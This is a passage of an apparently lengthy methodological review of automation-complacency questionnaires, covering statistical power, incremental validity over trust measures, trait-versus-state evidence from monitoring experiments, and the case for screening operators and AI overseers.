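A study needs about 225 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of this size at the usual 5% significance level. With 24 people, the chance is about 14%. With 40, it is about 21%, and a median split would lower it further. Even Leidheiser's study, with 82 people, would have had only about a 39% chance if Leidheiser had tested the correlation directly. Studies of this size should therefore usually produce null results, even if the questionnaire has some validity.

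Small studies also make positive results less trustworthy. With 24 people, a correlation is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.40 in either direction. If the expected correlation is 0.19, any significant result must be at least twice that size. Researchers who look at several traits, subgroups and tasks are likely to eventually find a significant correlation that looks impressive.

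The poor quality of the tests explains much of the confusion, but it isn't evidence that scores and monitoring are linked. For the CPRS, a weak link seems more likely than a strong one. Its statements hardly mention checking, and its scores did not match the age differences in behaviour in either study that compared age groups. The eye-tracking study found no link, though it may have been small. The NASA result is the best evidence for the scale because it appeared in the predicted condition, but its figures are too strange to rely on without a replication.

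There are no behavioural results for the AICP-R's Monitoring scale. Its statements are closer to monitoring behaviour than the CPRS's are, so it has a better chance of predicting that behaviour. This makes the scale worth testing, but it can't be assumed to work without that test.

A good test would need many more participants or a better measure of behaviour. Giving each person 20 failures instead of five would raise the reliability of the detection rate to about 0.79 and reduce the number of participants needed from about 225 to about 140. With a single staged failure, the test would need about 700. Recording gaze or information checking would also make the test less dependent on failures, provided researchers first tested whether each person's monitoring was similar in two separate sessions.

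The researchers should also choose the workload, the automation's reliability and the main measure of monitoring beforehand, so that a null result would be evidence against the questionnaire. With 225 people, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. Correcting for the assumed measurement error would widen the interval for the true correlation to about −0.21 to 0.21.

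## Checking that the scale adds to trust, personality and attention measures

A complacency scale is worth using only if adding it to existing measures of trust in machines, proneness to boredom and concentration improves predictions of who will miss automation failures. Psychologists call this incremental validity. People who trust machines, get bored easily or struggle to concentrate may miss more failures, so the scale could be redundant even if a large study one day shows that people with high complacency scores also miss more.

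### Overlap in the 2019 survey

The 475 people who took the AICP-R also completed several older questionnaires. One had six statements, such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", about propensity to trust, which is a person's general readiness to trust machines before knowing a particular one. Two short scales covered the perfect automation schema, one measuring high expectations of automation and the other measuring the all-or-none belief that a system that makes an error must be broken. Another questionnaire asked how much people like doing several tasks at once.

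The table shows how these measures correlated with the complacency scales and with stated monitoring in the survey's imagined situations.

| Older measure | CPRS | Alleviating Workload | Monitoring scale | Stated monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| High expectations | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| All-or-none belief | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
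| Preference for multitasking | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The CPRS and Alleviating Workload correlate with propensity to trust about as strongly as they do with each other. After correction for measurement error, the CPRS's correlation with trust rises to about 0.67. So the CPRS seems to largely measure how readily people trust machines, which fits its focus on whether devices are safe and dependable.

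The Monitoring scale's correlation with trust is only about 0.19 after the same correction, so it clearly measures something other than trust. It also isn't just a measure of how much people like to multitask.

The CPRS measures more than trust. The AICP-R's developers tested a model in which propensity to trust was a general attitude underlying all the other scales. The CPRS, Alleviating Workload and high expectations were fairly closely related to it, but the Monitoring scale was not. This model fitted worse than one that kept every scale separate (chi-squared of 2,324 against 2,087). Neither model fitted well, as their CFIs of 0.81 and 0.84 were below even the lenient standard of 0.90.

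### Testing what the scale adds

A partial correlation shows whether the part of a scale that is unrelated to trust predicts anything. If $c$ is the complacency score, $m$ is monitoring and $t$ is propensity to trust, then

$$r_{cm \cdot t} = \frac{r_{cm} - r_{ct}\,r_{mt}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ct}^2)(1 - r_{mt}^2)}}$$

For the CPRS, the top of the fraction is −0.08 − (0.54 × −0.15), which is almost zero, so the scale's slight correlation with stated monitoring disappears among people who are equally trusting. The partial correlation for Alleviating Workload is also near zero, at 0.02. For the Monitoring scale, it is −0.36, only slightly weaker than the original −0.38.

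Researchers use regression in steps to compare a new scale with several older measures at once. They first predict the behaviour from the older measures, then add the new scale and see how much more of the variation they can explain. They should choose the order beforehand. Some software selects the predictors automatically, but this tends to pick up chance patterns.

In the 2019 survey, the CPRS and the four older measures together explained about 6% of the variation in stated monitoring. Adding the two AICP-R scales raised this to 16%, and the Monitoring scale accounted for nearly all of the gain. This is a good result, though it probably looks better than it is because the scale and the outcome are worded similarly.

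A new scale can also seem to add something just because the older measure was unreliable. High expectations is the measure most likely to cause this problem, since its alpha was only 0.69. But correcting its scores for measurement error weakens the Monitoring scale's partial correlation only from −0.34 to −0.32, so its unreliability doesn't explain the result.

Showing that a scale improves on the predictions of existing measures can take far more people than showing that it predicts an outcome on its own. Suppose the CPRS and propensity to trust each correlate at 0.20 with the number of failures people miss. A study would need about 195 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the CPRS's correlation. Because the two measures overlap, the CPRS's partial correlation after controlling for propensity to trust would be only about 0.11, and a study would need about 630 people to detect it. Under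 the same assumptions, detecting the Monitoring scale's partial correlation would take about 260 people.

### Trust and expectations as predictors

Merritt and Ilgen described propensity to trust in 2008 as a stable, trait-like tendency. It is an obvious alternative to a complacency scale because both apply to machines that a person hasn't used yet. But in 2019 it predicted stated monitoring only weakly, and it did not contribute significantly once the regression included the other older measures. That makes sense, because people can trust a machine and still check it, for example when their job requires it.

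High expectations predicted stated monitoring better, with a correlation of −0.25. People who expect automation to perform almost perfectly have less reason to watch it. All-or-none belief hardly predicted stated monitoring, but in an earlier study it predicted how much trust people lost after an error. It might be more relevant to how closely people watch after a failure than before one.

Both scales had poor internal consistency, so Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) wrote a new version, described in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*. Its reliability was acceptable, but it predicted people's views of a system's trustworthiness, their intention to rely on it and their endorsement of its use only about as well as the old version did. Better reliability alone would have improved prediction only slightly, since raising alpha from 0.69 to 0.85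 would strengthen a correlation of 0.25 to about 0.28. None of the three outcomes was monitoring, so how well the new version predicts complacency is unknown.

Someone's trust in the particular system they are using should be more closely related to their behaviour than any general attitude is. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system's reliability rose, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding.

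The experimenters changed the system's reliability, and both trust and monitoring changed with it, so the result doesn't show that trust caused the poorer monitoring. To show that trust matters for individual differences in monitoring, researchers would need to find that, among people using equally reliable systems, those who trust the system more miss more failures.

Trust in the current system is also a poor control variable. A general disposition might make operators trust a new controller too quickly and therefore stop checking it. A regression that includes their trust in the controller would then hide the disposition's effect, because the disposition acts through that trust. A fair test of a complacency scale should control for characteristics people had before they used the system, such as propensity to trust.

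*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) validated a 12-item questionnaire on trust in AI systems and a three-item short form. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and that the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. Neither result shows whether people check the system, or whether their trust is justified.

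### Personality and boredom

There is little direct evidence that conscientious people check machines more carefully. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) measured personality and the tendency to verify and think critically about AI output. Among 290 American adults, this tendency correlated at only 0.07 with conscientiousness, which was not significant, and at 0.21 with extraversion. Both measures were questionnaires, and the personality questionnaire had only three statements per trait. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a general personality test will identify people who check carefully.

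Boredom is a more plausible rival explanation, because watching a reliable machine is dull. Bhana surveyed 273 pilots at a large American airline for *Correlating Boredom Proneness and Automation Complacency in Modern Airline Pilots*. The pilots completed one questionnaire on boredom proneness and another, based on 562 NASA incident reports, on how often they had lapses such as failing to cross-check the automation.

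Pilots who were more prone to boredom reported more complacent practices, but the correlation was only 0.18, which explains about 3% of the variation. How bored pilots said they were on most of their flights correlated more strongly with complacent practices (0.31). Pilots who reacted emotionally to boredom also reported more of these practices (0.29), while those who were good at keeping themselves interested reported slightly fewer (−0.14).

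Even these modest correlations may be too high. A pilot willing to admit boredom is probably also more willing to admit skipping a cross-check. Bhana did not observe any monitoring, and pilots can't report a mode change they never noticed.

Boredom proneness may still be worth including in a validation study. If the NASA study's correlation of 0.60 with the CPRS is right, boredom proneness overlaps with the CPRS even more than propensity to trust does.

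### Missing failures while trying to watch

Poor monitoring doesn't always come from a lack of inclination. Some people look at the display regularly and fail to see what is wrong. A simple way to separate the two is to write the chance of catching a failure as

$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{look in time}) \times P(\text{notice} \mid \text{look})$$

One operator might look at the display in time for 90% of failures but notice only half of those, catching 45% overall. Another might look in time for only 45% but notice all of them. They have the same detection rate, but only the second is neglecting the display. A lecture about complacency would not help the first, who might need a clearer display or an alarm.

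Complacency scales should mainly predict how often people look, and tests of ability mainly what they notice. The distinction is imperfect because people who find monitoring exhausting may stop looking. Bhana explains that newer vigilance research treats sustained watching as hard, stressful work, and that performance can begin to fall within about five minutes.

The best evidence that ability matters comes from *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, which describes an experiment where 85 people monitored automated aircraft functions. They took standard tests of sustained attention and of working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time. People with better scores reacted slightly faster to an initial failure. Their advantage was larger for a subsequent failure, to which people often respond late because they are still absorbed in the earlier problem.

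The experiment compared test scores with observed reactions. But the larger advantage was in handling one failure after another, and a person can be bad at that without being complacent.

Prinzel tried to hold ability constant in the self-efficacy study. The participants, most of them student pilots, spent half an hour watching pairs of lines and pressing a key when a pair was slightly taller than usual. The more confident and less confident halves did equally well. A week later, when they had to back up automation while doing other tasks, the more confident half averaged 0.89 on A′ and the less confident half averaged 0.74. If there were no false alarms, those scores would mean catching about 78% and 48% of failures, respectively.

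The less confident people monitored the automation poorly only when its reliability was constant. When its reliability varied, they monitored about as well as the confident people, so a general inability to handle several tasks at once doesn't explain the difference. Prinzel concluded that a low opinion of one's own ability can encourage complacency, regardless of actual skill.

The design is clever, but the numbers are hard to believe. The F-value of 247.82 for self-efficacy implies that the two groups of 15 differed by almost six standard deviations, with practically no overlap. Psychological questionnaires almost never separate people that cleanly. The role of self-efficacy deserves another test, but this effect size is too doubtful to use in planning one.

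A study of a complacency scale can control for ability without matching people on it. Researchers can first have everyone monitor the gauges without automation and record the share of faults each person catches. They then enter this detection rate into the regression before the complacency score. If the score still predicts who misses failures when automation takes over, differences in eyesight, attention and skill at the task are unlikely to be the reason.

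### Questionnaires about complacency towards AI

Several questionnaires from 2025 and 2026 are about people who use AI systems to write, analyse or advise. Few of them use the term "complacency", and they differ in whether they measure a disposition, a habit or a state.

Le and Kunz treat AI complacency mainly as a state that depends on how a job is organised, although their definition, a tendency to neglect checks intentionally, sounds like a disposition. In one of their experiments, its link to low accountability was strongest when the task was complex and the workload was heavy.

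Their questionnaire has better behavioural evidence than most. In an experiment, 200 people each reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop, two of which contained planted errors. One wrongly said that the shop was open around the clock. Each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting a wrong post by about 75% for one of the wrong posts and 60% for the other. Scores made no significant difference to whether people accepted the correct posts, so high scorers weren't simply accepting everything more often.

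In another experiment testing incremental validity, Le and Kunz measured complacency and overreliance in 239 people. They define overreliance as deferring to an AI system because one believes it has superior expertise. With both measures in the statistical model, complacency significantly predicted whether people accepted a wrong email, and overreliance did not. But the coefficients were 0.34 for complacency and 0.26 for overreliance, with standard errors of about 0.15, so the experiment doesn't show that complacency was the better predictor.

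It is less certain that the questionnaire measures only a state. The analyses related complacency to how accountable each person *felt*, not directly to the instructions that Le and Kunz randomly assigned. A person who generally takes responsibility might feel more accountable and also check more. The planted errors also don't separate people who read every word but miss the mistake from people who don't check, and only the second group fits the definition of complacency.

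Nosrati and Motaghi (2025), in *The AI Complacency Model*, also describe complacency as a state. In their theory, people who see an AI system as reliable move from careful thinking to mental shortcuts and become less vigilant. How far this happens depends on their knowledge, mental capacity and available time. The theory could guide the design of a questionnaire but doesn't include one.

#### Dispositions and habits

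The 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, by Lau and colleagues, explicitly measures a disposition, which includes verifying AI output, wanting to understand how AI systems work, and reflecting on the consequences of relying on them. A high score should mean low complacency. Scores were unrelated to a measure of people's desire to look good (r = 0.01), which is reassuring because people might exaggerate how careful they are.

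In a test of the scale against behaviour, 191 people judged whether 12 statements from a ChatGPT-powered chatbot were true. Half were false. Some came with a useful source link, while others had an irrelevant link, a broken one or none. People who scored higher on the scale were more accurate and reported checking more often and in more ways.

This comes closer to observed error-catching than any published test of the AICP-R. But people completed the scale after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done. Accuracy also depends on what people already know, and ten participants listed things like their own memory as a way of checking.

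Other questionnaires ask about habits, such as a 2025 scale by Hou and colleagues, reviewed by Verí, that people complete after solving a problem with AI. It sorts their behaviour into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Its developers checked this grouping on large sets of responses, including some from a second problem-solving activity, but the responses are still self-reported.

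*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) introduces a similar scale for students and compares their answers with interviews of 14 of them. Students who scored high on critical evaluation described questioning and verifying AI output. One student used AI sparingly because of a disputed accusation of cheating, but someone who saw only the scale scores could easily mistake this for a deliberate learning strategy.

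Valland and Urban, in *Generative AI Use Patterns and Metacognitive Outcomes in University Students*, adapted statements about automation errors from aviation and medicine for 269 European students. In preliminary results, they describe errors of commission as low (1.90 on average) and errors of omission as moderate (2.39). Because these are ratings of the students' own habits rather than counts of errors, a student who never notices that the AI was wrong would report very few errors.

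Self-ratings of competence can't replace these questionnaires. Verí combined three studies that compared how much people thought they knew about AI with their test scores. The average correlation was only 0.055 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.16), though all three studies came from one research programme.

General beliefs about AI may not help much in predicting overreliance either. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks in which an AI system sometimes gave wrong recommendations. The West Point participants followed the wrong recommendations less often, but neither beliefs about AI nor experience with it reliably predicted who followed them.

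### Choosing a measure by purpose

The gap is larger for AI systems that take actions themselves. Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test of a person's overall ability to supervise such a system, which includes limiting its permissions, noticing when its plan no longer makes sense, and checking that it has done what it reports.

An employer that mainly wants to know whether staff currently check an AI system may not need a questionnaire. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests recording how often people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. The employer could also plant occasional errors to see whether staff catch them.

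| What the user wants to know | Suitable measure | What it measures | Evidence on monitoring or catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inclined to leave automation unwatched | Monitoring scale, with propensity to trust and high expectations for comparison | Disposition | Stated monitoring only |
| Who is keen to hand work to automation | Alleviating Workload scale | Attitude | No link with stated monitoring |
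| How new results compare with older studies | CPRS, with propensity to trust | Attitude, largely trust | Mixed results from small studies |
| Who will readily trust an unfamiliar machine | Propensity to trust | Disposition | Weak link with stated monitoring |
| How much people trust the system they use | Short trust scale of McGrath and colleagues | State | Predicts intention to rely, not monitoring |
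| Who can notice and handle failures | Tests of working memory and attention, plus a trial of manual monitoring | Ability | Faster reactions to failures among 85 people |
| Who tends to verify AI output | Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | Disposition | Better accuracy in a fact-checking task |
| Whether a job encourages people to skip checks | AI complacency questionnaire of Le and Kunz | Mainly a state | High scorers accepted more planted errors |
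| How people worked with AI on a recent task | Reliance scale of Hou and colleagues | Habit | People's own accounts |
| How much staff check now | Records of checking, plus planted errors | Behaviour | Direct observation |

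## Separating a lasting trait from a passing state

If complacency is partly a trait, an operator who neglects the chlorine controller this week should tend to neglect it in three months, and to neglect other controllers too. Everyone may miss more failures on a busy shift, but the people who monitor least on quiet shifts should still be among those who monitor least on busy ones. Researchers have tested whether questionnaire answers stay stable over time and whether monitoring changes with the situation, but they have hardly tested whether the same people monitor poorly on different days and with different systems.

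### Stability of questionnaire answers

The main evidence for stability is a retest of the CPRS. Three months after first taking it, 44 of the 139 students completed the scale again and mailed it back to Singh and colleagues. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87 (95% interval about 0.77 to 0.93), and even the lower bound is a fairly strong correlation.

However, the 44 students who replied may not be typical. About 38% of the women replied but only 20% of the men, and students who mail back a questionnaire may also fill it in more carefully than the rest, which would raise the correlation. The sample was also small by recent standards. Lau and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 90 people to retest their scale on critical thinking in AI use, and they tested 92 after one week and 122 after two.

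Lau and colleagues also used an intraclass correlation, which falls when everyone's scores shift, even by the same amount. If three operators who scored 20, 25 and 30 all gain five points, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67. The CPRS figure appears to be an ordinary correlation, so it can't show whether the students as a group had become keener on automation.

Stable opinions about particular devices also raise a retest correlation. A student who likes cash machines and distrusts computer-aided surgery will probably hold both opinions three months later, which helps to reproduce the same total score. Such opinions do not raise alpha, which the 1993 eigenvalues limit to about 0.72, or 0.83 on the most generous reading. If the retest figure of 0.87 is right, some of the stability probably came from views about single devices rather than a general disposition.

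Even a perfect retest correlation would show only that people's opinions last. If monitoring depended entirely on workload and on how often the machine had recently failed, students' opinions of automatic landing systems could still be stable over three months, with a retest correlation of 0.87. Verí reports the same figure for a questionnaire about dependency on generative AI, which is a different construct. Such a correlation could come from a learned attitude, a general tendency to neglect machines, or an attitude that has no effect on behaviour. To show that monitoring is stable, researchers have to observe it more than once.

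### Differences between people on one occasion

People differed widely in the 1993 multitask experiment. In one ten-minute block, up to half of those with constant-reliability automation caught no failures. That result alone does not establish that they were complacent by disposition.

Chance could explain much of this. Of the 12 people in the constant-reliability group, six had only two failures to catch per block and six had seven. Suppose all 12 had the same one-in-three chance of catching each failure. Someone with two failures would miss both 44% of the time, and someone with seven would miss them all 6% of the time. About three in ten such experiments would have at least one block in which half the group caught nothing, even though everyone was equally attentive.

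A larger experiment gives a better idea of how much of the spread is not due to chance. In *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009) had 120 students do a similar simulation for an hour, with automation that caught 25%, 50% or 87.5% of malfunctions. In every condition, some students caught no malfunctions in at least one block. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation that chance would produce if everyone in a condition had the same true detection rate. It assumes 16 malfunctions per block, as in the 1993 study.

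| Malfunctions caught by automation | Failures left per block | Average detection rate | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 | 59% | 34 points | 14 points |
| 50% | 8 | 46% | 37 points | 18 points |
| 87.5% | 2 | 42% | 33 points | 35 points |

With only two failures per block, chance accounts for the entire spread. With eight or twelve, the spread is about twice what chance would produce, so either people really differed or individuals varied a lot from block to block. Someone with the average detection rate of 59% would miss all 12 failures in only about one block in 45,000. (This treats the published standard deviations as describing single blocks. If they describe each person's average over the hour, people really differed in all three conditions.)

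These students could do the task, because the experimenters admitted only people who had scored at least 60% on monitoring during manual practice. But after each test session, the experimenters gave feedback on tracking and fuel management, the two manual tasks. Some students may have taken this as a hint that the gauges mattered less and chosen to ignore them from then on. They would appear to have a lasting trait, but might have monitored well the next day with different feedback.

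### How much the situation matters

#### Practice

Extra practice made almost no difference in the 2009 experiment. Students who practised with the automation for 60 minutes caught 48.6% of failures, and those who practised for 30 minutes caught 49.3%. With 60 students in each group, the true difference could be as large as about 13 points in either direction. The automation's reliability mattered more. Detection rates for the least and most reliable versions differed by 17 points, or about half a standard deviation.

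*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which 60 minutes of practice without automation was no better than 30. In another experiment it describes, people took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of a long automated session and then caught more of the automation's failures. Practice may therefore need to interrupt automated work, and ten minutes of it then may help more than an hour beforehand.

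#### Experience of a failure

A single failure can have a much longer effect. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start, and all of them received one at the end.

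Among the 44 students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, though it is small in percentage points because nearly all the students checked nearly all the readings. Among all 88 students, 2 of the 44 with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 without one.

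The difference in checking lasted through 20 correct diagnoses. Trust fell sharply after the early failure but partly recovered as the aid kept working. So a person's stated trust can return towards its old level while they keep checking carefully.

This result also shows why consistency within one session is weak evidence for a trait. Reichenbach and colleagues assigned students to the groups at random, so the lasting difference came from one event at the start. A researcher who knew only that some students had checked less in all four half-hour blocks could easily have attributed the difference to personality.

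Trouble-free use did not have the opposite effect. After five correct diagnoses in a row, 6 of 44 students accepted the wrong one, and after 20, 5 of 44 did. This counts against the feedback loop in which uneventful use makes people more complacent, though two hours is short compared with months of routine. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also conclude that failures have stronger effects than good experience, but they probably used the same data.

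#### Workload

In the 1993 experiments, people caught nearly all failures when monitoring was their only task, so workload seemed to have a very large effect. But different people took part in the single-task and multitask versions. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, isolated the effect better by testing the same 96 people under both high and low workload. Participants were worse at detecting failures when workload was high.

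Each person watched three automated displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Detection hardly varied with reliability, and eye-tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among the displays. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as trust in the system as a whole. Differences between systems may matter little to people who watch them side by side, but averages can't confirm this, because they would also look equal if a third of the participants favoured each display.

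#### Fatigue

In the 1993 theory, fatigue is one of four conditions that turn complacency potential into complacent behaviour. In the life-support simulation, however, participants checked diagnoses more thoroughly when they were tired. Thirty-two engineering students worked one session during the day and one at night, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they opened 97% of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and spent 22.7 seconds checking, compared with 19.6. These differences are about 0.4 standard deviations of the within-person change.

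The tired students were also less likely to be misled. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 1 of the 16 students who saw it at night accepted it, compared with 7 of the 16 who saw it during the day. The tired students seem to have compensated for their sleepiness by taking more care over the main task, which slowed their responses on a secondary one.

This result may not apply to an operator watching gauges that have no alarm at four in the morning. In the simulation, an alarm announced each fault, so the students only had to check the diagnosis after being alerted. They also knew that the aid could be wrong, and they had lost one night's sleep rather than working nights for a month. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that every unpleasant condition will bring out complacency.

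#### Averages and rankings

None of these effects rules out a trait. Suppose three operators catch 90%, 70% and 50% of failures on quiet shifts, and 60%, 40% and 20% on busy ones. Each operator's rate falls by 30 points, but their ranking stays the same, and the correlation between quiet-shift and busy-shift rates is 1. If they instead catch 40%, 20% and 60% on busy shifts, the average still falls by 30 points, but the correlation is −0.5. The two results can't be told apart from the averages alone.

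Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that monitoring declined on average as people gained experience, but this doesn't show whether the same people did worst each time. The fatigue experiment recorded each student's checks in two sessions a week apart, so its data could show whether the same students checked least in both. It offers only a hint of consistency within a session. Among the students who met the wrong diagnosis during the day, the seven who accepted it had opened 75.5% of the necessary readings on average, and the nine who rejected it had opened 94.9%. A correlation between the two sessions would be more informative, although it would be imprecise with 32 people. An observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.72.

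### Questionnaires that measure a state

Unlike scores on a trait scale, scores on a measure of a passing state should change with the situation. Holthausen (2020), in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, asked people about their trust in a particular driving situation. Their scores were distinct from general trust in automation and differed between a video in which the automation nearly failed and videos without a failure. The short trust scale of McGrath and colleagues also measures a passing state. A correlation of 0.87 between tests before and after a serious failure would be a bad sign for a state measure if it meant that the scale had missed differences in how people reacted to the failure.

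Timing matters more for a state measure than for a trait scale. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which people using an AI assistant report their trust after each problem. The hypothesis is that each report predicts whether they accept the assistant's recommendation on the *next* problem. The paper also notes that, in earlier studies, propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance.

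Trust and complacency can occur separately, as in the students who checked carefully while their trust recovered. A state measure of complacency would use questions about checking in the last hour or on the last task, which people may not answer frankly. In the interviews for *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, some students said they had handed whole tasks to an AI system in the past, but none reported doing it now. All 14 students also described relying on AI in several ways, depending on the task and the situation, so it would have been wrong to assign any of them to a single type.

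Psychologists can use a latent state-trait model to separate lasting differences from passing ones. People complete the same measures on several occasions, and the model divides each score into a lasting part, a part specific to the occasion, and error. A limited search for work up to 2026 found no such study of how people monitor or rely on automation, and none that observed the same people monitoring different systems on different days.

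### A study that could decide

A suitable study would have many people supervise several systems, each on at least two days. Every session would include busy and quiet periods and many staged failures. After removing the average differences between systems, days and workloads, the researchers could divide the remaining variation in detection rates into four parts:

- person: some people monitor better than others across all systems and days
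- person by system: someone monitors one system better than their general level would suggest, every time they use it
- occasion: someone has a good or bad day with all the systems
- error: luck, and anything peculiar to one person's session with one system on one day

Suppose, as an invented example, that the shares are 0.20 for person, 0.30 for person by system, 0.15 for occasion and 0.35 for error. People's scores on the same system on different days would then correlate at 0.50, because they share the person and person-by-system parts. Scores on different systems would correlate at 0.35 on the same day and 0.20 on different days. In a real study, researchers would measure the correlations and calculate the shares from them.

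A retest on one system can make a trait look stronger than it is. In the example, more than half of the 0.50 correlation between two days with the same controller would disappear when people moved to another controller, so the 0.50 alone might wrongly suggest a moderately strong trait.

A generalisability coefficient shows how well an average over several sessions reflects the general differences between people. With $n_s$ systems, each used on $n_o$ occasions, it is

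$$G = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{ps}^2/n_s + \sigma_{po}^2/n_o + \sigma_e^2/(n_s n_o)}$$

where the variances are those for person, person by system, occasion and error, in that order. For four systems on two occasions, this gives

$$G = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.044} \approx 0.51$$

The next table compares this with other ways of observing each person. The last column gives the square root of $G$, which is the strongest correlation we could expect from a perfect questionnaire about the general tendency.

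| Systems | Occasions | Sessions per person | Generalisability | Strongest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Eight sessions on one system measure a person's general tendency much less well than eight sessions spread over four systems, because repetition can't average out how the person responds to that particular system. Most laboratory tests of the CPRS used one system, so they may have had little chance of showing a strong correlation with a general tendency, however good the questionnaire was.

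If only a plant's current controller matters, the calculation changes because the person-by-system part is useful information rather than noise. One session would then have a generalisability of 0.50, and two sessions on different days would have 0.67.

Such a study would be expensive. With 200 people, a single correlation of 0.20 between two systems on different days would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.33. Averaging over many pairs of systems would narrow the interval, but at eight sessions per person, the study would need 1,600 sessions. Recording how often people check would help, though people can check and still accept a wrong answer. In the 2010 experiment, five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it.

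Staged failures can also create lasting differences between people who started out alike, and adding participants would not solve this problem. Someone who happens to notice a failure in the first session may check more carefully from then on and so notice more failures later, while someone who happens to miss it gets no such warning. Their scores could then differ consistently, and the analysis would count the difference as a trait. The researchers could tell everyone about every failure after each session, but this might remove the complacency they want to study. It may be better to begin with several sessions without failures, measure only checking in those, and stage the failures at the end.

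### What each view predicts

The four views of complacency potential lead to different expectations about the shares.

| What the score reflects | Person | Person by system | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learned attitude | Large if attitudes spread between devices | Large if they do not | Small unless a bad failure affects people differently |
| A general tendency | Largest | Small | Small |
| A tendency towards one system | Modest | Largest | Small |
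| Mainly the situation | Small | Small | Small |

If the situation matters most, people working under the same conditions should have similar detection rates, apart from chance differences, while average rates should differ a lot between busy and quiet periods. The shares describe only how people differ from one another, so the researchers should also report the size of the average differences between periods.

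If complacency is specific to a system, it should also change over time, and in this design those changes would be included in the error share. To distinguish them from luck, the researchers could score odd-numbered and even-numbered failures separately. If both scores show that someone has become careless with one system since the previous session, the change is probably real.

The invented shares best fit the system-specific view, with a smaller general tendency as well. Whether real shares look like this is unknown, but data from the 2019 workload experiment could provide a first estimate without new participants. Each of the 96 participants watched three displays under two workloads, so a reanalysis could test whether those who neglected one display when they had little else to do also neglected the other two when they were busy.

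## Deciding whether to screen operators and AI overseers

On the evidence so far, an employer that rejected applicants for scoring high on a complacency questionnaire would probably turn away more adequate monitors than poor ones. The scores could still be used to decide who gets extra training, because a mistake there does much less harm.

### The case for screening

Merritt and colleagues hope that a better understanding of who tends to become complacent will let employers direct help to those people in safety-critical jobs, where investigators have named complacency as a factor in several major accidents. A short questionnaire costs almost nothing and can provide a score before an employer has any record of how someone monitors automation. Merritt and colleagues make their hopes conditional on further research supporting the scale, and they don't suggest using it to reject anyone.

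An employer could use the scores to reject applicants, assign people to posts or choose whom to train. A wrong score does the most harm when it is used to reject someone, so rejection needs the strongest evidence. That evidence would show that the scores of real applicants for the job predict how well they monitor after being hired.

Assigning people to posts requires different evidence. Suppose a supervisor has to put one of two operators in charge of the chlorine controller and picks the one with the lower score. If the correlation between scores and poor monitoring is 0.20, the supervisor will pick the better monitor about 56% of the time. If it is 0.40, the figure is about 63%. But the other operator still has to work in another post, so the choice helps only if monitoring matters more in one post than in the other, or if the second operator would monitor a different system better.

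Screening mistakes matter least when choosing whom to train, since a careful person who takes an unnecessary course loses only an afternoon. The employer still needs to know whether high scorers benefit more from the training than low scorers, and a correlation between scores and missed failures doesn't show this. Some people may score high because they have decided, after some thought, that monitoring is a waste of time, and a course may not change their minds.

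### What a cut-off would achieve

Suppose 1,000 people apply for monitoring jobs, 30% of them would be poor monitors, and the employer rejects the 200 with the highest complacency scores.

| Correlation between score and poor monitoring | Poor monitors among the 200 rejected | Adequate monitors among the 200 rejected | Share of poor monitors among the 800 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than a lottery) | 60 | 140 | 30% |
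| 0.20 | 80 | 120 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 103 | 97 | 24.6% |
| 1 (perfect) | 200 | 0 | 12.5% |

At 0.20, the employer rejects 120 people who would have done the job adequately and hires 220 poor monitors, instead of the 240 it would have hired at random.

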